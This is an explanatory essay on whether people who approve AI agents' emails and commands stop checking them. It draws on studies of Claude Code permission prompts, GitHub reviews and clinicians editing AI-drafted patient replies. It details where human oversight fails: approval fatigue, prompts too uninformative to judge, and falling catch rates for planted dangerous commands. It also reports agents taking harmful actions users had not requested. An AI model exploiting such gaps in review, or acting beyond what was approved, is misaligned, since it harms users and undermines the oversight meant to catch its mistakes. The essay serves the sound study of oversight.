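# Does human approval of AI-drafted messages decay into rubber stamping?

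## What approve-before-send review is and how to tell whether it works

In approve-before-send review, an AI agent writes a message and a person must approve it before it goes out. The agent is a program built on a language model, with access to the person's mailbox, calendar or chat, and it can carry out a task in several steps without instructions for each one. Makers of these agents commonly require approval before sending. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Microsoft's office software, gives email as its example of a sensitive action, for which the program pauses and shows a dialog where the user approves or cancels. Similarly, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, and according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks before every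 Gmail send, reply or forward.

Approve-before-send review lets a person stop a draft in which a language model has got a name, a price or a promise wrong. It is unclear whether that person still reads the four-hundredth draft as carefully as the fourth. Rubber stamping means approving a draft without the examination that would reveal a fault, and a faulty draft is one that a careful, informed reviewer would change or stop. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that makers tell users to review and double-check while giving them almost no means of doing it well. They argue this in a position paper and do not measure it. Testing their claim on email requires care in choosing what to count.

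### One approval, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a small furniture workshop whether delivery can move from Tuesday to Thursday and whether last month's quote of $1,240 still stands. The agent looks through the thread and perhaps the calendar, then drafts a reply saying that Thursday is fine and the price is still $1,420. The reply is polite and fluent, but it swaps two digits in the price.

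The agent now stops, and the owner of the workshop sees a request for approval. Its contents depend on the product. Microsoft says Cowork previews the content of a draft email; for some other actions, Cowork shows only a summary. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The tester in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* clicked "Details" to review the exact email and then clicked "Allow", which suggests that seeing the full text took one extra click.

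None of these displays shows the old quote next to the new draft. A reviewer can spot a rude sentence or the wrong recipient from the draft alone, but to spot a wrong price they must remember the right one or look it up. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, which covers an agent named Work, has the most demanding instructions on this point. It asks users to check facts, names, dates and numbers against the source, and to read anything meant for a customer from end to end. Users can also open each step the agent took and see which data came back. The checklist is sound, but for a two-line reply it may be more work than writing the reply.

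Cowork then offers a button named for the action ("Send"), a "Don't ask again" option for similar actions in the same conversation, "Approve All" when several requests are waiting, and "Cancel". It doesn't list an option to edit, but smaller products built around email do. For example, alfred_'s *Drafts & approvals* lets the user approve in one tap, edit, ask for a rewrite or dismiss the draft. Even there, objecting takes more effort than approving, because the user has to work out what is wrong and usually type something. Cowork's "Approve All" makes approving easier still by combining several decisions into one.

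When the owner clicks "Send", the message goes out. Mistral warns that users may press its stop button too late, and that they should treat an action that has reached the outside system as done.

The owner gets little feedback after approving a message. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* tells users to look in Outlook when the result of a send is unclear, because an error message does not prove that nothing went out. That shows whether the message was sent, but not whether it was right. The owner has to learn about a wrong price from the customer, who may never mention it. One customer pays the extra $180 without noticing, and another buys elsewhere without giving a reason. Until somebody complains, missing a fault feels the same as correctly approving a message, whereas a needless objection takes up the owner's time immediately. So people learn a lot from everyday reviewing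 about how much time checking takes, but very little about the harm that comes from not checking.

### What "decay" can mean

People who worry about rubber stamping usually imagine a reviewer who used to read the drafts and no longer does. Three different kinds of decline fit that description, and each requires different evidence.

One kind of decay happens within a single sitting. An owner who reviews forty drafts in a row might read the fortieth less closely than the fifth. Psychologists call the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one monitors for them the vigilance decrement. If that is the cause, a break should help, and a researcher can look for it by comparing how closely the owner reviews early and late drafts in the same session.

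Reviewers' attention also weakens over weeks of use. After the approval dialog has appeared hundreds of times with no bad result, people respond to it less, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes something similar among programmers, who click "approve" so often that they gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It calls this "approval fatigue". A fair test would compare the same reviewer in the first and twelfth weeks, at the same point in the session, so that ordinary tiredness is not mistaken for a long-term change.

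The remaining decline depends on the agent's reliability. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. To test for this decline, a researcher would vary the fault rate, giving comparable reviewers, over comparable hours, agents that make many mistakes and agents that make few.

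With this last decline, the review can get worse while the outcome gets better. If 30 drafts in 1,000 are faulty and the reviewer stops 80% of them, 6 bad messages go out. If the agent improves until only 3 in 1,000 are faulty, and the reviewer slackens and stops 50%, 1.5 go out on average. The share of faulty drafts stopped can also fall without any change in the reviewers, which could mislead anyone measuring it. A better agent probably stops making the obvious mistakes first, so the remaining faults are harder to see.

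By the third month in an ordinary office, the owner has approved thousands of drafts, the agent's maker has released a better model, and the afternoon queue is longer because the agent handles more of the mail. These three changes happen together, so a record of clicks is not enough to separate their effects.

A reviewer who stops half of the faulty drafts on the first day and half on the hundredth is reviewing poorly but has not declined. The owner who never sees the old quote, for example, may miss wrong prices from the start, even when alert and willing. A single low score is not enough to distinguish this from decay, and most remedies for tired reviewers, such as breaks and shorter queues, would not help.

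People can also decide to check less, and the products let them. Mistral recommends manual approval for functions that send or change things "until you trust" the connection. OpenAI offers an "Always allow" option to some personal accounts but not to members of managed workspaces. In Claude's Auto mode, an automated check replaces many of the approval prompts, and Anthropic warns that it can miss risky actions. Someone who switches off the prompt knowingly ends approve-before-send review for those messages, and the setting leaves a record of that choice.

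An owner might read every reply that contains a price and approve every "thanks, see you at three" without reading it closely. The second habit is rubber stamping by the definition above, but it may also be a sensible way to use limited attention. That depends on which replies contain the serious mistakes, and the owner may be wrong about which ones do.

### Why the approval rate cannot reveal rubber stamping

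The approval rate is the share of all drafts, sound or faulty, that the reviewer approves. Makers of these tools can easily measure it because every click is recorded. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. A rate that high does not by itself prove that users approve without reading.

A reviewer who catches every faulty draft and one who reads nothing can have the same approval rate. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 drafts at random without reading any also approves 97%. Since only 3% of the drafts are faulty, those random rejections catch about one faulty draft on average (0.9), and the other 29 go out.

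The two differ in their catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer corrects or stops, which is 100% for one and 3% for the other. An edit counts as a catch only if it removes the fault, so an owner who makes the greeting warmer but leaves the incorrect $1,420 in place has not caught the error.

A little algebra shows why no amount of cleverness with the approval rate will help. Write *p* for the share of drafts that are faulty, *H* for the catch rate, and *F* for the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate *A* is then

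*A* = 1 − [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

Of these four quantities, only the approval rate is known. When faults are rare, the catch rate barely affects it. If *p* is 3%, a drop in a reviewer's catch rate from 80% to zero raises the approval rate by only 2.4 percentage points. The approval rate depends mostly on how often people interfere with drafts that were fine.

Other data in the log help a little. If someone approves a 300-word email after two seconds, they did not read it. But a draft can also sit open for two minutes while its reviewer is on the phone, so a short time is much better evidence of not reading than a long time is of reading. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which drafts were faulty. This takes either a second, independent and careful reading of the drafts, including approved ones, or planted errors, which are faulty drafts that an investigator mixes in with the real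 ones.

### Seeing a fault and objecting to it

Even the catch rate is an incomplete measure, because a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything. When the rate falls, the reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but now want more evidence before rejecting one. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a blip on a noisy screen, separates these two explanations.

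The theory assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, strong or weak. Faulty drafts give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some faults are subtle and some sound drafts read oddly. Picture two bell curves of equal width side by side. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere along the line and objects to whatever lies beyond it. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the catch rate *H* and the rate of needless rejections *F*:

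*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in units of standard deviation. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.50) is 0; *z*(0.80) is 0.84, *z*(0.05) is −1.64 and *z*(0.01) is −2.33. A *d'* of zero means that the reviewer does no better than chance. A positive *c* means a lean towards approving. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for what is here the catch rate, which causes some confusion between the two literatures.)

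Suppose a reviewer starts out with a catch rate of 0.80 and rejects 0.05 of the sound drafts. Some months later, the catch rate is 0.50 and the reviewer rejects only 0.01 of the sound drafts. The catch rate has fallen mainly because the reviewer has become much readier to approve, as shown by the rise in *c* from 0.40 to 1.16. Their ability to tell flawed drafts from sound ones, measured by *d'*, has declined only slightly, from 2.49 to 2.33.

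The catch rate would also fall from 0.80 to 0.50 if the reviewer read five drafts in eight exactly as before and approved the other three unread. The rate of needless rejections would then fall only by the same proportion, from 0.05 to about 0.03, and this time *d'* would drop to 1.86. The cases compare as follows for the 1,000 drafts with 30 faults.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Sound drafts rejected | Approval rate | Faulty drafts sent | *d'* | *c* |
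|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.05 | 93% | 6 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Readier to approve | 0.50 | 0.01 | 98% | 15 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Passes three in eight unread | 0.50 | 0.03 | 95% | 15 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 97% | 29 | 0.00 | 1.88 |

The remedy depends on which change has occurred. A reviewer who notices an odd-looking price and lets it go may need a reason to object or an easier way to do it, while one who never opened the draft needs to open it. The change of criterion is also easier to sympathise with than the word "decay" implies. At the start, this reviewer made about 72 objections per 1,000 drafts, about 48 of them to drafts with nothing wrong. After the shift, the reviewer made about 25 objections, of which 15 were justified. To the reviewer this looks like an improvement, because they can't see the nine additional faulty messages that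 went out.

A lower *d'* does not by itself show whether a reviewer skipped drafts or was tired and read them badly. A reviewer who approves everything is the clearest case of rubber stamping, but *H* and *F* are then both zero, so *z* has no finite value and *d'* is undefined unless the analyst applies a correction. The estimates are also imprecise when there are few faulty drafts. A reviewer who stops 15 out of 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds. If only 3 drafts in 1,000 are faulty, it takes 10,000 real drafts to collect even those 30.

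## What happens when people approve AI agents' actions

Researchers can plant errors instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. Anthropic has done this on a large scale, though with computer commands rather than messages. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's machine. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. As in approve-before-send review, a language model proposes an action and a person decides whether to allow it. But a command is harder to review than an email, because the reader has to work out what the code will do.

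### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment built only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

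Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command and the other 910 approved it. Allowing for chance, the true rate for people like these is probably between 12% and 16%. About 17% of testers who met the command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The catch rate fell by about seven-tenths, but that decline accounts for very few of the misses. If testers had kept catching 17% of the dangerous commands, they would have stopped about 179, which is 36 more than they did. The decline therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%, and the other 874 would have happened anyway. The exact split depends on how many testers met their dangerous command late, which Anthropic does not report. But even if every tester had met it after 50 prompts, when the catch rate was 5%, 874 of the roughly 1,000 misses would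 still have happened at the early rate.

However, Anthropic does not say how many prompts "early" covers. If attention collapsed within the first four or five prompts, an average over the first twenty would hide the drop, and very fast decay would look like failure from the outset. A catch rate for the first prompt alone would distinguish the two.

### Does the fall from 17% to 5% show people getting worse?

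Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study does not show any individual's catch rate falling. It compares testers who saw the command early with those who saw it late. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", and does not say whether the timing was random.

If the dangerous command was swapped in after a fixed time or at a fixed stage of the work, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be the ones who click fastest, and they might have approved the same command at prompt five. Random placement would reduce this problem but not remove it, because only testers with long sessions get past prompt 50. A cleaner experiment would include only testers who will answer 60 prompts and randomly assign the dangerous one to come 10th or 55th.

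The change over the session is unlikely to be due to late commands being harder to recognise. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, and the share it blocked stayed flat however long the session had been running.

The article doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so a reader can't separate their sensitivity (how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones) from their criterion (how readily they rejected commands of either kind). In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate (a large assumption, since these are different people doing different work), their sensitivity, measured as *d'*, would have fallen from about 0.9 early in a session to about 0.2 after 50 prompts. By then they would have been rejecting dangerous commands hardly more often than commands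 in general.

The testers' situation could have raised or lowered the catch rate. They may have checked less because they were not guarding their own projects, or because they believed that no command in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know that somebody is evaluating them are often more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a developer protecting a live database, and it is even less reliable for the owner of a furniture workshop approving emails to customers.

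The same article offers some evidence from real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. So serious mistakes do get past people who are working on their own code. It is unclear how often this happens, because Anthropic does not say how many harmful actions users stopped, and some of the harmful ones may have run under a standing permission, without anyone clicking to approve them.

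Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. In the article, it announces that an automated check will replace manual approval as Claude Code's default on several plans, and evidence that people review poorly strengthens the case for that change. Anthropic adds that the change makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours on large tasks. This interest is a reason to want the missing details, such as the position of the swap and the rate of needless rejections, before relying on the decline, though it doesn't make the count of 143 suspect.

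In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on an independent software blog, Willison (2026) accepts the main point of Anthropic's article and calls confirmation fatigue real. Willison asks for more independent confirmation of a different claim, about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The post also reproduces a chart caption that describes the participants as "paid developers", while Anthropic's main text calls them "paid professional testers". The difference could affect how often participants missed dangerous commands from the start, because someone who can't read shell commands fluently will miss a dangerous one at the first prompt as easily as at the fiftieth.

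### Commands, plans and standing permissions

By August 2026, the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts had risen to 97%, from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Users may be reading less, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad commands, and the mix of users and prompts also changed. The rate also leaves out actions that users' rules and settings allow without a prompt. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and about 62% had at some point either switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

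Claude Code can present a plan before starting work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no to the tool. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but they can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

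Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs of many agents and notes that most prompts in working products show a raw command on one line, the least informative form. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) criticises prompts for showing commands without their effects on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper traces 31 of the 290 reports it analyses to such uninformative approvals, and 80 to users who had switched to automatic approval.

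Even a fresh, willing reviewer fails when the approval prompt leaves out what they need to judge the action. The workshop owner who approves a wrong price without seeing the old quote is in much the same position as the developer who approves `python3 setup.py` without seeing what the script does. Uninformative prompts may therefore explain the failures that occur before any decay. They probably explain less of the result in Anthropic's experiment, where the planted command was visibly dangerous, at least to someone who can read commands.

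### Lost attention, or another way of supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users use full auto-approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent on about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so on about 9%.

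Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step seldom need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for approval, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The first trend alone could also mean that people get tired of prompts and turn them off, but Anthropic's internal figures fit the more favorable explanation. From August to December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent really had improved that much, checking it less was reasonable.

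Interruptions are a poor measure of how often users catch mistakes, though. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Users who auto-approve everything also have longer stretches of work to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, and these figures don't show whether they were watching.

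The curves also combine changes in individual users' behavior with differences between users. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. The right-hand end of the curves therefore includes only very heavy users, while the left-hand end includes everyone. Anthropic mentions two other complications: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings start everyone off approving each action.

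If people were replacing one kind of supervision with another, those who give an agent more autonomy should compensate with other safeguards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign of this. Developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review, in 48 of 77 pairings of a type of work with a type of action. None of the 110 pairings of autonomy with a safeguard, such as restricting the agent's access, showed a reliable link. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that people are substituting one kind of supervision for another, because the survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample and asked about safeguards rather than whether developers watched the agent work.

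64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, the category nearest to sending a message. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

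Among developers who were aware of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did in case heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but a warning in the product's help pages seems unlikely to make users much more careful.

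*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time to see whether individuals change, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each of the 400 reviewers judged at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes that a person examines before they go in) from AI agents in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's history, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

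Approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so easier reading doesn't obviously explain why reviewers approved them more often. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also reduced their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the work just as deeply.

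The comments are weak evidence that reviewers became less careful. A comment on a line of code usually points out a problem, so if the agents' code had fewer problems, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they still read every line. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues concede that they have no direct measure of code quality. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that was presumably time spent waiting for a reviewer to start. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, the study shows the same people changing over months, but without a set of known faults it can't measure what share of them reviewers catch.

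Even if programmers rely on interrupting as a deliberate strategy, that strategy transfers badly to messages. Interrupting works when the reviewer can stop the work halfway or test it before release, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually suited to this. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An owner who stops reading drafts and plans to step in when something goes wrong will usually do so after the customer has read the message.

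### Reviewers who check and still miss

Review can fail in ways quite unlike clicking without reading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The silent defects broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants had to pass those checks before submitting their work, and were told in the instructions that passing did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

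In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, would reveal the error, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants corrected 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Noticing something odd without correcting the fault did not count. A breakdown of the two rounds shows that most of the participants who failed had done some checking of their own.

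| Stage reached on silent-defect tasks | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

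Only six of the 71 attempts relied on the required tests alone, so nearly all the reviewers would have looked diligent in an activity log. But in 23 attempts, people used generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they had the evidence of the fault in front of them and didn't recognize what it meant.

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They learned how their solutions had done after the first round, but their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. A reviewer's confidence in a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is fine. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must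 have gone into repairing the defect.

People can also be fully engaged and still follow the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysis specialists an agent that favoured one of two defensible choices, with a coin flip deciding which. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neither choice was wrong, so this measures influence, not missed errors.

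Participants in the programming study caught more errors in the second round than in the first, which is evidence against simple decay. They checked about as often as before but chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. Seeing their first-round scores may have caused this; one participant decided that there "might be a trap in the questions" and became more careful. Practice with the tasks may also have helped, and the study can't separate the two because everybody received their scores. Six tasks in one session are also little evidence of how carefully someone will check their four-hundredth email. But the result does show that catch rates can rise with experience, at least when people find out what they missed, which the workshop owner rarely does.

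The kind of defect mattered at least as much as the round. Participants caught 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but 1 of 12 in a scheduling task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Participants who rated their programming skill higher resolved more defects, from 17% among six beginners to 57% among seven advanced programmers. Previous experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

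Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Across all tasks it seemed not to, since participants resolved 39% of silent defects before they had encountered a visible failure in that round and 40% after. But they resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that pattern held up, a single correct task would be enough to undo the caution that a mistake had produced, and a reliable agent does almost all its tasks correctly.

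This finding may not hold up. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and if they had made one more catch, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would have been about 14%, by the standard test for small counts. The paper also reports a 40% catch rate for silent defects after a visible failure, but its counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, a difference of exactly one catch. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

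## How people handle messages that an AI has drafted

The best-documented case of people reviewing AI-drafted messages before sending them comes from medicine. Patients write to their doctors through a portal, which is a website or app connected to the medical record. Since 2023, some large American health systems have had a language model draft the replies, and a doctor, nurse or assistant decides what to send. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these people are doing their own jobs, and some have worked with the drafts for months.

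### What the logs count as using a draft

When a patient sends a message, the software passes it to the model, often with part of the patient's record, and displays a draft reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals could click "Start with Draft", begin a reply from scratch or use their usual reply window, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

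A draft counts as used once somebody clicks "Start with Draft". This includes drafts that a nurse opens this way and then deletes entirely to start again, but not those that a nurse reads and borrows an idea from while typing a fresh reply. All other drafts count as discarded, including any that nobody read. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the message sent. Correcting one digit of a dose therefore counts as a smaller edit than making the greeting warmer.

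The New York staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time. This is presumably a share of the messages that people answered. The model drafted replies even to the 80% of messages that never got a response, so if the figure were a share of all messages, nearly every reply would have begun as a draft, and Mandal and colleagues would hardly call that low. Starting from a draft saved little time, with a median of 331 seconds compared with 355 from scratch.

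Use was similarly low elsewhere. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one of them, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are percentages of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost as the model wrote them.

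### What low use rules out

The New York staff started from 19.4% of the drafts, so they were not rubber stamping wholesale. But that figure does not measure how many faults they caught in the drafts they used.

Mandal and colleagues found that staff preferred concise drafts with plenty of information, and that physicians leaned towards shorter ones while support staff liked a warmer tone. A reader can judge length and tone at a glance, without checking whether the advice is right, so some staff may have chosen drafts quickly, even if they chose sensibly.

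The hospital software also makes it easy to ignore a draft, because users can open a blank reply with one click. When an email agent stops to ask for approval, it presents its draft as the message to be sent, and the owner of the furniture workshop has to object to get anything else. Low use of drafts in hospitals is therefore weak evidence about how often people would object to an agent's email.

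Use in New York rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined the prompts, the standing instructions the model follows when writing. The obvious explanation is that the drafts improved, but staff may also have grown used to the tool over the same period. At the hospital with 17.5% use, refining the prompts reduced complaints about the drafts but did not change how many drafts people used. Use there later reached 35.8%, after nurses joined the pilot. The rate can therefore rise because different people are using the drafts, even if nobody's habits have changed.

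Many of these early drafts were also not very good, and their readers knew it. Only 5 of the 43 Colorado doctors and advanced practitioners who answered a survey agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-universal need for edits in real-world pilots. People have good reason to read drafts that usually need work. The worry is that they will rubber-stamp drafts once few need edits, and hospitals are getting closer to having such drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians who compared replies to 51 messages expected to do less editing on drafts from two systems that a hospital ran itself than on drafts from Epic, a widely used medical record system.

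In Colorado, every outgoing draft carried a line saying that it was "automatically generated and then edited by" a named member of staff. The line was the same whether that person had rewritten the message or changed nothing, so a patient could tell little from it about the review.

### How far a draft steers the reply

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied what doctors do with AI-drafted replies to patients. In 2023, they had GPT-4 write 100 scenarios in which cancer patients asked about symptoms, and an oncologist corrected them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 such messages unaided. Each then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 messages until they considered them fit to send, which produced 156 assessments of drafts.

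According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the drafts were acceptable without any editing 58% of the time. In 11 assessments (7.1%), the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one, a risk of death. The study tested an early model on invented patients, and today's models are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date. They also measure dangers in the unedited drafts rather than dangers the doctors missed.

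The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies closely resembled the drafts in the kinds of content they covered, and differed clearly from what the doctors wrote unaided. Despite their length, the drafts contained instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, and descriptions of what the doctor would do less often than the doctors' own replies did. They more often contained general education and advice on self-care.

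Doctors who started from the same draft also agreed with each other more. Chen and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.10 for unaided replies to 0.52 for edited drafts. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The increase could be an improvement, since doctors who disagree as much as they did unaided cannot all be giving the best advice. But a gap in one draft can also turn up in every doctor's reply. Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias, in which people use a machine's output in place of their own search for evidence.

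*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and another told the model what to change. The doctors who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, but they did correct plain mistakes. For example, one doctor replaced an assurance that no needle goes into the eye with a statement that some steps do use needles.

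The doctors were more forgiving of advice they merely disagreed with. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The doctor would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong". This doctor noticed the difference, so inattention doesn't explain the decision. In signal detection terms, the doctor's criterion had shifted, so they needed more evidence to change advice already in the draft than to write different advice themselves.

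However, following the draft often led to better answers. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. Harmful ratings were rare in both groups, with 14 for unaided answers and 7 for edited drafts. In Nigeria, too, clinicians rated health workers' replies as safer when the workers had a GPT model's help, according to *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*. A reviewer who defers to the draft may therefore send better messages on average than one who ignores it, but still miss a draft that should not be sent.

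### What clinicians would have written instead

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, presented in July 2026), a larger and more recent analysis, shows how far AI drafts can be from what the reviewer would have written. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. Clinicians wrote the replies themselves, although Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft them. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models, then compared the models' drafts with clinicians' replies in test sets of 100 to 300 messages.

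A separate model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for a match in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as additions the clinician would have to make, and leftover material in the draft counted as deletions. On this measure, the best drafts would save a clinician 25% to 26% of the editing, while a reply by a different clinician would save only 24%. The score therefore measures how much a draft differs from what one person would have written, and much of that difference is ordinary variation between professionals.

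Doctors often make few changes to AI-drafted messages. In Chen's study, oncologists cut 9 words out of 169, and in Sharma's, eye doctors left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. The specialties and models differ, so these numbers can't be combined into a single estimate, but they suggest that people send a good deal that they would never have written themselves.

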